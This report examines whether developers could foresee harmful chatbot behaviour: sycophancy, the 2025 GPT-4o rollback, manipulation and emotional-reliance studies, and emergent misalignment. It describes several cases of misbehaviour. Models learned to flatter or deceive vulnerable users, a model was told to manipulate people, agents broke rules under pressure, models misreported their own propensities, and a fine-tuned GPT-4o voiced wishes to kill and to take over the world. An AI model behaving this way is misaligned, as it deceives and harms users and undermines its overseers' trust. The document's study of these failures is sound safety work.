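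In the therapy setting, the researchers also trained the model with only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning they would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else proper advice. Public tests for sycophancy, including those from Sharma's team, often showed little or no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

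The remedies they tried also worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling.

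All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would teach a chatbot to manipulate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less than it seems, since a small minority of such users was enough to teach the chatbot manipulation. By November 2024, there was a published warning about this type of reward signal.

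### How much of the blame belongs to approval

The link between approval and sycophancy now looks weaker than the early papers suggested. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example responses, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

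One of the largest increases came from a final round of training that rewarded correct answers on checkable tasks. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this final round. Someone inspecting the reward signals for anything that favoured flattery would probably have passed over that round.

These models, however, learned from curated datasets, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by their own users. Who does the rating seems to matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared three sets of human preferences, measuring how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data from crowdworkers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena (a public site where people vote between replies to their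 own questions), and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries.

Much of that agreement was with users who were right. Claims about morality or relationships that the researchers' grading model judged wrong are more informative. For these, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among the crowdworkers, who were playing the part of a user, and −2.3 among the international annotators, who slightly preferred to see the user corrected. This fits the conjecture that people judge agreement most leniently when it is with themselves, although the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and models.

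So in early 2025 a careful developer could have expected rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings to make it agree with users more, particularly on personal matters, but could only have guessed by how much.

### From a new reward to a rollback

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company examined it separately. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

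A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal takes one point off for a flattering reply, and the thumbs signal adds two. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal carries the rest, a flattering reply loses 0.7 points overall. If the main signal carries only 60%, the same reply gains 0.2 points, so training rewards flattery even though each signal scores it the same as before.

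The memory change may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such evidence in other models. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

The finished candidate did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions, including those on behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. However, some expert testers reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet included its research on emotional reliance and mirroring (a model echoing the user) in the release process.

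OpenAI went with the good numbers despite the unease of a few experienced people. It began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. OpenAI later said that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company could see on 27 April that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began returning to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

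### What the New York Times found

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the April version, known internally as HH, was one of a handful of finalists and stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone later gave it a "vibe check" before the release and said that it felt off. The team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language.

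The Times's sequence of events matches OpenAI's, but the warning it describes seems more specific. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. These statements could both be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. Even so, a complaint that a model flatters people is much stronger evidence than a vague feeling that it is off.

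The accounts also differ on the cause. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. In its first statement, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but in a longer analysis a few days later it attributed the problem to several changes. Before either appeared, an OpenAI model designer had blamed the system message, in a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025). Since the company's own staff needed several days and the finished model to settle on an explanation, an exact diagnosis beforehand was probably impossible.

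Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at maths, science and coding, but its public statement said that users now had a version with "more balanced" behaviour.

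### Testing the charge of hindsight

Warnings are easy to find in hindsight, so it helps to separate what people wrote or said before the launch from what they concluded afterwards. Two days before the rollout, Crouse (2025), in the press article *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, described users complaining that the March version was too eager to please and did not push back even on their worst ideas. She also noted that in February OpenAI staff had said they wanted to eliminate "empty praise".

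Tests were available too. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a benchmark published in March, measures how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta withstand repeated challenges from a user. In one set of results, a model's accuracy fell from 75–79% after the first follow-up to 60–65% after the seventh.

| Date | Evidence before the launch | What it allowed OpenAI to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A researcher describes the risk of "sycophant models" | The kind of behaviour |
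| 2022 | Anthropic develops a test for sycophancy | The kind, with a way to measure it |
| October 2023 | Sharma and colleagues find sycophancy in five assistants, two of them OpenAI's | The kind, and a tendency in OpenAI's earlier models |
| November 2024 | Williams, Carroll and colleagues train a model on simulated thumbs-up ratings | The kind, linked to this type of reward |
| February 2025 | OpenAI staff say they want to end "empty praise" | A tendency in ChatGPT at the time |
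| 22 April 2025 | Crouse reports complaints about the March version | A tendency in the version just before |
| Before 24 April 2025 | Testers say that HH feels off | A tendency in HH itself, unmeasured |

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of behaviour, since its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. It also had partial evidence of the tendency: the previous model was flawed, a new reward pushed in the same direction, and testers were uneasy. But nothing in the record would have let anyone forecast how often the updated model would be sycophantic.

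Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concern goes back to 2020, when she tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders. This shows that people inside the company had foreseen this kind of harm long before the update, but not that they knew what HH would do.

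OpenAI's best defence is that the testers' unease about HH may not have been a reliable warning. Nobody has published how often they felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If they objected to every second candidate, their unease about HH was weak evidence of a problem, and a company that always deferred to them would release very little. The favourable A/B test was also evidence that users liked the model.

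But the A/B test could not have settled whether the model was sycophantic. People tend to enjoy sycophancy, at least at first, so a sycophantic model and a good one can both earn more thumbs-up ratings and return visits. The same bias affected both the training reward and the test meant to check the result. A developer could have foreseen this without knowing how HH would turn out.

It is less certain that an off-the-shelf test would have caught the problem. *TRUTH DECAY* measures whether a model gives up correct answers, while users of HH complained mainly about praise. The 2023 experiment is closer to that complaint, since it tested whether assistants praise a text more when the user wrote it. Public tests had missed the behaviour that the simulated thumbs-up training produced, but that behaviour could be confined to a few vulnerable users. HH flattered so widely that ordinary users noticed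 in a weekend, so a modest set of conversations written to test for flattery would probably have revealed the problem.

### OpenAI's reply and its promise

OpenAI wrote in its analysis that it "can't predict every issue." It said it tests extensively for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, but often discovers subtler or newer problems, such as a change in tone, only through real use. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

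This is hard to dispute as a general statement, and the OLMo result supports it, since sycophancy there grew in a round of training that had no obvious connection to approval. It is a weaker excuse for HH, because the company only needed to check for a fault that it had already told its models to avoid.

OpenAI largely accepted this point in the changes it promised. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over personality problems, as well as deception and hallucination. Indirect measurements or testers' judgement would be enough to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI also planned to let users opt in to an early-testing phase and give direct feedback, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

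Under this promise, the testers' unease in April 2025 would have been grounds for stopping HH. OpenAI could still have released it, because the company set no limit on sycophancy and did not say how many objections are enough to block a release. Relying on judgement can catch faults that nobody has learned to measure. But it also leaves the decision with people who have just seen that users love the new version, and makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its word.

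### Predicting one model from others

A developer can also look at models from other companies. If they all flatter users who talk about their personal lives, the next model probably will too. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared nine models from six companies, including three models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that how well this kind of inference works depends on the behaviour.

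They used nine sets of tests and divided each into conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an exam subject, such as law or chemistry, and they recorded how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on a wrong one. They then used the other models' average to predict in which subjects a given model would do this most. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.67 for sycophancy and 0.83 for capability, meaning how many questions a model got right in each subject. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean the predictions were no help.

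Part of the remaining error is noise from small samples. To remove it, the researchers estimated the highest correlation c that even a perfect predictor could reach, and calculated the share of the variation that is specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with the other models' average. If c were 0.9 for sycophancy, for example, the share would be 1 − (0.67/0.9)², or about 0.45.

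The share was about 0.04 for capability, since models largely find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. It was 0.62 for breaking rules under pressure in PropensityBench, and about 0.97 in a test where the model works as an airline's booking agent and a customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids. In the airline test, the correlation with other models was −0.09, so knowing which requests led other agents to break the rules did not help predict which would lead a given model to do so.

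The extreme figure rests on only seven conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar use the shares to rank the tests, not as exact quantities. The shares would also change with a different group of models. But the ranking is awkward for release decisions, because developers already measure capability most thoroughly, and capability is the easiest behaviour to infer from other models. It is much harder to infer what an agent will do with tools and a persistent customer.

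These figures describe which situations bring out a behaviour, but not how much of it a model shows overall. Two models could show the behaviour in exactly the same subjects, one 5% of the time and the other 50%, and the correlation would be perfect. When Blandfort and Pawar used the other models' average to predict the actual rates, the predictions were off by an average of 18 percentage points across the tests.

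Current models also tend to be sycophantic in similar situations, but to different degrees. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that models tended to be more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores overall, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest. A developer could use the shared pattern to decide where to test a new model, but would still have to test it to learn how sycophantic it was.

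Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for testing it. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation and asked models how often they would misbehave in it, the answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28). Models also gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

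For HH, the closest comparison was its predecessor. Blandfort and Pawar did not study successive versions of one model, but a new version shares most of its training with the last, so we can reasonably expect the same faults unless the developer has tried to remove them. Users were already complaining that the March version flattered them, and the main relevant change since then was a reward for pleasing users. This was reason enough to test for sycophancy first in April, although OpenAI could not have predicted from it how bad the result would be.

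## Manipulation and dependence measured in people

A tester can often spot sycophancy by reading a model's replies and seeing that it agreed with a user who was wrong. Manipulation and emotional reliance are harder to find this way because the harm is a change in a person. For example, "I'm always here if you want to talk" is a kind reply to someone who has had a bad day, but it may further isolate a man who has read it every night for two months and no longer answers his friends.

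The effect also depends on the person. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes five common kinds of emotional reliance on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. All five tended to come with dependence and negative emotions, but the mix of harms varied with the participant, their circumstances and their relationship with the companion. When one participant was having trouble in a romantic relationship, the companion repeatedly blamed the participant's attachment patterns. This upset the participant, though someone else might have welcomed the same advice.

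Manipulation takes more skill than fostering dependence. A manipulative model has to change what someone believes or does, and a clumsy attempt may fail. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its justifications were poor. Testers can therefore measure both how good a model is at changing minds and how often it tries to do so by manipulative means. But a chatbot that is friendly, patient and available at any hour can become a habit without changing anyone's mind, so testers learn little about whether people will come to depend on it by measuring its maximum ability.

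### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues covered public policy, finance and health. The team recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They defined manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, as opposed to rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments that the person can weigh.

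Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of about equal size. One group read information cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved. The other two chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had only a hidden goal in one group ("non-explicit steering") and also had instructions to manipulate in the other ("explicit steering").

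Afterwards, participants marked their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to consult an adviser, and they could give up some of their bonus to support a campaign group, back their investment strategy or try the supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. People who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model counted as switching sides if they crossed the midpoint. Everyone else counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The table gives the share of participants who made each change, calculated from the published counts.

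| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
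| Finance | Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues compared the groups by odds ratios. In finance, 316 people who talked to the openly manipulative version of the model strengthened their view and 328 did not. Among those who read the cards, 99 strengthened their view and 489 did not. The odds ratio is (316/328) / (99/489), or 4.76, the largest in the study. Finance was also the only subject in which talking to the model made people significantly more willing to commit money.

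The model influenced participants much less on health topics. The version with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views significantly less often than the cards did. The cards were unusually persuasive here, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants rated the hidden-goal version 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made it repetitive. A developer who had tested only finance would have thought the model far more influential than a developer who had tested only health.

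Responses also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between Britons and Americans showed no significant difference. In health and policy, Indians were more willing to act or pay, even though they strengthened their views less often. But these comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they measure how readily people in each country responded to one-sided material, not how much the AI added. The policies discussed also differed by country.

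### Whether more manipulation works better

The experiment tested only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, under two sets of instructions, so it cannot show whether models that manipulate more often are also more effective manipulators. In public policy, the model had about the same effect on people under both sets of instructions, although it used manipulative techniques much more often under one.

In finance and health, the version told to manipulate did significantly better on three of the four measures of belief but on none of the measures of action. The researchers did not count manipulative techniques in those conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulation caused the difference. Participants in the health conversations also found that version more knowledgeable and helpful, so it may have done better there because they enjoyed talking to it more.

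In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while blaming an out-group and sowing doubt about other sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and cause may run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also made many such comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

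Frequency and effect did not move together, so developers need to measure both. They cannot skip the expensive trials with people and only count manipulative techniques in transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the count also matters in its own right, because an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning wrongs them even if it fails.

The count is uncertain because another language model did the counting. That model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. This uncertainty matters most for the figure closest to ordinary use. When the researchers told Gemini only to help a simulated person reach a decision, with no hidden goal, it used a manipulative technique in 1.9% of replies. The counting model could have produced that whole figure by wrongly flagging one clean reply in fifty.

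*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google's summary of the work, adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Google still uses these experiments to test new models, and its safety framework now includes an exploratory capability threshold for manipulation. The experiments are better suited to testing against a capability threshold than to forecasting ordinary use, because the model nearly always had a hidden goal.

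### A month with ChatGPT

A single conversation is too short to measure dependence, so OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day.

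The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at separation from it) and compulsive use.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

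Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. Because they chose how long to talk, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end far better than any of the chatbot settings did.

Among people who talked for the same length of time, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. But the engaging voice also kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Because the analysis holds time constant, it leaves out this longer use, which is one of the main ways an engaging voice might do harm.

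Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with greater dependence. A developer who looks for dependence only in intimate conversations might therefore miss some of it.

### A small group of heavy users

OpenAI and the same MIT researchers also studied real use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months.

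Even among these heavy users, most triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

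This concentration makes trials hard to interpret, because they usually report averages. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 2% of its users, raising their loneliness by one standard deviation (a typical distance between a person and the average), and does nothing to the rest. The average rises by only 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ standard deviations, at the usual level of significance, a trial with two equal groups needs about

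n = 2 × (2.8/δ)²

people in each. With δ = 0.02, that is 39,200 per group, or about 78,000 in all. A trial of a thousand people would very probably find nothing, and a developer could honestly report no significant effect on loneliness.

### Adjusting a model's friendliness

A trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, came closer to isolating what the model itself contributes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, much as a drug trial varies the dose. They found a direction v in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to relationship-seeking, such as expressing emotion or claiming life experiences. They then added a multiple of it while the model ran:

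h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the model's internal numbers at a given moment, and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

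People who talked to the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth of 0.28 and that models had been growing warmer each year. The trial used Llama 3.1 70B, which was far smaller than the leading models of the time, so a model did not need exceptional ability to make people attached.

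The warm versions did not measurably change people's wellbeing, with an average effect on emotional health of 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error ±0.05). Giving the model access to earlier conversations had no effect on wellbeing either. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, so the emotional conversations seem to have neither helped nor harmed them.

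The averages again hide variation between people. By the end, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is far from a clinical diagnosis, and some participants will have shown it only because of random variation in their ratings.

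The trial also helps explain how training on user ratings can go wrong. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who trains the next model on ratings of single conversations is using ratings collected when a warm model's advantage is largest.

### Agreement, companionship and a break from AI

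Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked whether AI sycophancy affects people's relationships over time. Their longest of five studies divided 1,364 Americans into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. The chatbot agreed with people in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged people in the third. The fourth group had no chatbot.

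Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeable chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it instead of to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This difference of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

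These participants did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own opinions. The drop in satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it needs to be replicated. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it mostly to people comparing their friends unfavorably with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk to.

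Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness for up to a week, about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, a wellness chatbot improved students' wellbeing over six weeks. Daily texting with a randomly chosen student peer worked better than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand.

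Evidence on longer-term effects is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with people. But nobody assigned participants to use the service, and nearly two-thirds did not take the second survey, so the study cannot establish what caused the lower wellbeing.

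In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty services to enforce it. The two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

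The break had no significant effect on people's mood or general wellbeing. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected their social lives to improve, although the one-day group's break was meant to limit this problem.

The most awkward finding for developers is that about 84% of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

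If that explains the result, a chatbot can make people lonelier without flattering them, trying to keep them talking or giving bad answers, so a test of its replies would not detect the problem. More capable models might increase the effect by answering more of the questions that people used to ask each other, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. A chatbot may need little skill to make people depend on its company, but it is less clear that this holds for every way chatbots displace people.

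### From a warning to a test

OpenAI's record shows that it was slow to make its predictions about emotional reliance more precise. In August 2024 the company published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and test results. According to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*, a press report from the time, the card had a section on emotional reliance that described early testers "using language that might indicate forming connections with the model". OpenAI had foreseen this kind of behaviour and had a first hint that GPT-4o could provoke it.

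The trial and the usage study followed in March 2025. They gave OpenAI evidence about which users were most at risk, and classifiers that could detect emotional cues in both users' messages and the model's replies. OpenAI still released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 in August, without testing for emotional reliance.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a new test, which measures the share of replies that followed the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The updated model scored 0.976, and the August model, tested retrospectively, scored 0.507.

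OpenAI deliberately built the test from cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the result does not mean that the August model fostered dependence in half of its conversations. This choice of cases also explains some of the improvement, because a model that fails in different places will tend to score better on a test made from another model's failures. Because the test depended on the August model's failures, OpenAI could not have run exactly this test before August. But it could have built an earlier one from conversations with GPT-4o, since it already had the warning, the users and the classifiers.

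### What the prevalence figures measure

OpenAI examined real traffic and estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, 0.15% of users would be 750,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, but one or two participants in a trial of 981.

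Such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose a classifier identifies 99% of attached users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are attached, it will flag about 1.15% of all users, and only about one in eight of those will be attached. A small change in the error rate would greatly change the estimate. OpenAI makes a similar point with an example from medical testing, and warns that its figures may change substantially.

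The 0.15% also describes users, not the model. Some of those people may have been lonely before they used ChatGPT, and the model may have answered many of them well. OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies related to emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real traffic after the update, but it did not say how common they had been, so outsiders do not know the actual rate.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The failure rate fell by 95% on the difficult test, from 0.493 to 0.024, and by 80% in real traffic. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o gave, but GPT-4o is older than the model used in the other two comparisons. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time across the sensitive topics they rated, so some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a good reply.

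### Later models and conflicting scores

OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard testing before release. Two weeks later, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported the first results. Both new models did slightly worse on the test than the ones they replaced. Early measurements from an A/B test with real users also suggested a decline for GPT-5.1 Instant, with low statistical confidence, but showed an improvement for GPT-5.1 Thinking, with high confidence.

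The results from the test and from real use therefore conflicted on whether GPT-5.1 Thinking was better or worse than its predecessor. They measure different things, because the test consists mostly of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, which are unlike most real conversations. A model could become slightly worse at recovering from such a conversation and still be less likely to start one. OpenAI released both models and said it would investigate further.

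Another disagreement appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice models. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports scores on two sets of emotional-reliance prompts, one from real users' voice conversations and one that OpenAI generated from its safety policies.

| Prompts | Old voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Old mini model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
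| Generated from policies | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Both new models did much better on the generated prompts. On the real prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor, although the difference was not statistically significant, and the smaller model did not improve. Yet OpenAI had built the real set around cases where the old models fell short, which should have favoured the new ones.

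OpenAI explains that the generated prompts are clear, deliberate examples of a risk, while real conversations are more ambiguous, have a longer history and include persistent attempts to steer the model. It adds that failures on the real prompts can be subtler and less severe. This is a fair defence of the scores. But dependence usually develops through subtle replies over a long history, so the real prompts are the better guide to this harm, though neither set is a sample of ordinary use.

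OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, both from real use and from people trying to provoke it. A model can improve overall while getting worse in one category, as the GPT-Live scores show. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

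## Why tests before release miss some behaviour

OpenAI missed the sycophancy of April 2025 because it had no release test for it, and a company can fix that by adding one. It is harder to deal with behaviour that appears in use even though the model passed a test for it. Training may have changed the model in an area that nobody thought to check. The test may have left out the circumstances that trigger the behaviour, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Some failures are also so rare that a test of any practical size will probably miss them.

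### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model, when asked about unrelated things, expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, neither of which appeared in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they picked afterwards for their interesting results, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

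According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So insecure code alone was not enough. It also seems to matter that the assistant in the examples gave people insecure code without saying so.

A company that had trained this model as a coding assistant would have tested the code it wrote. The company would have had no particular reason to ask what the model would do as ruler of the world, but questions like that revealed the change in its behaviour.

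In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for a cause inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training on bad code. When they asked a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal numbers into features that each respond to a certain kind of text. One feature that became more active after the bad training normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common.

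One possible explanation is that training a model on bad advice makes it act more like a character who would give such advice, and it may then show that character's other habits too. The model can imitate many characters because the text it learned from in pre-training is full of them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

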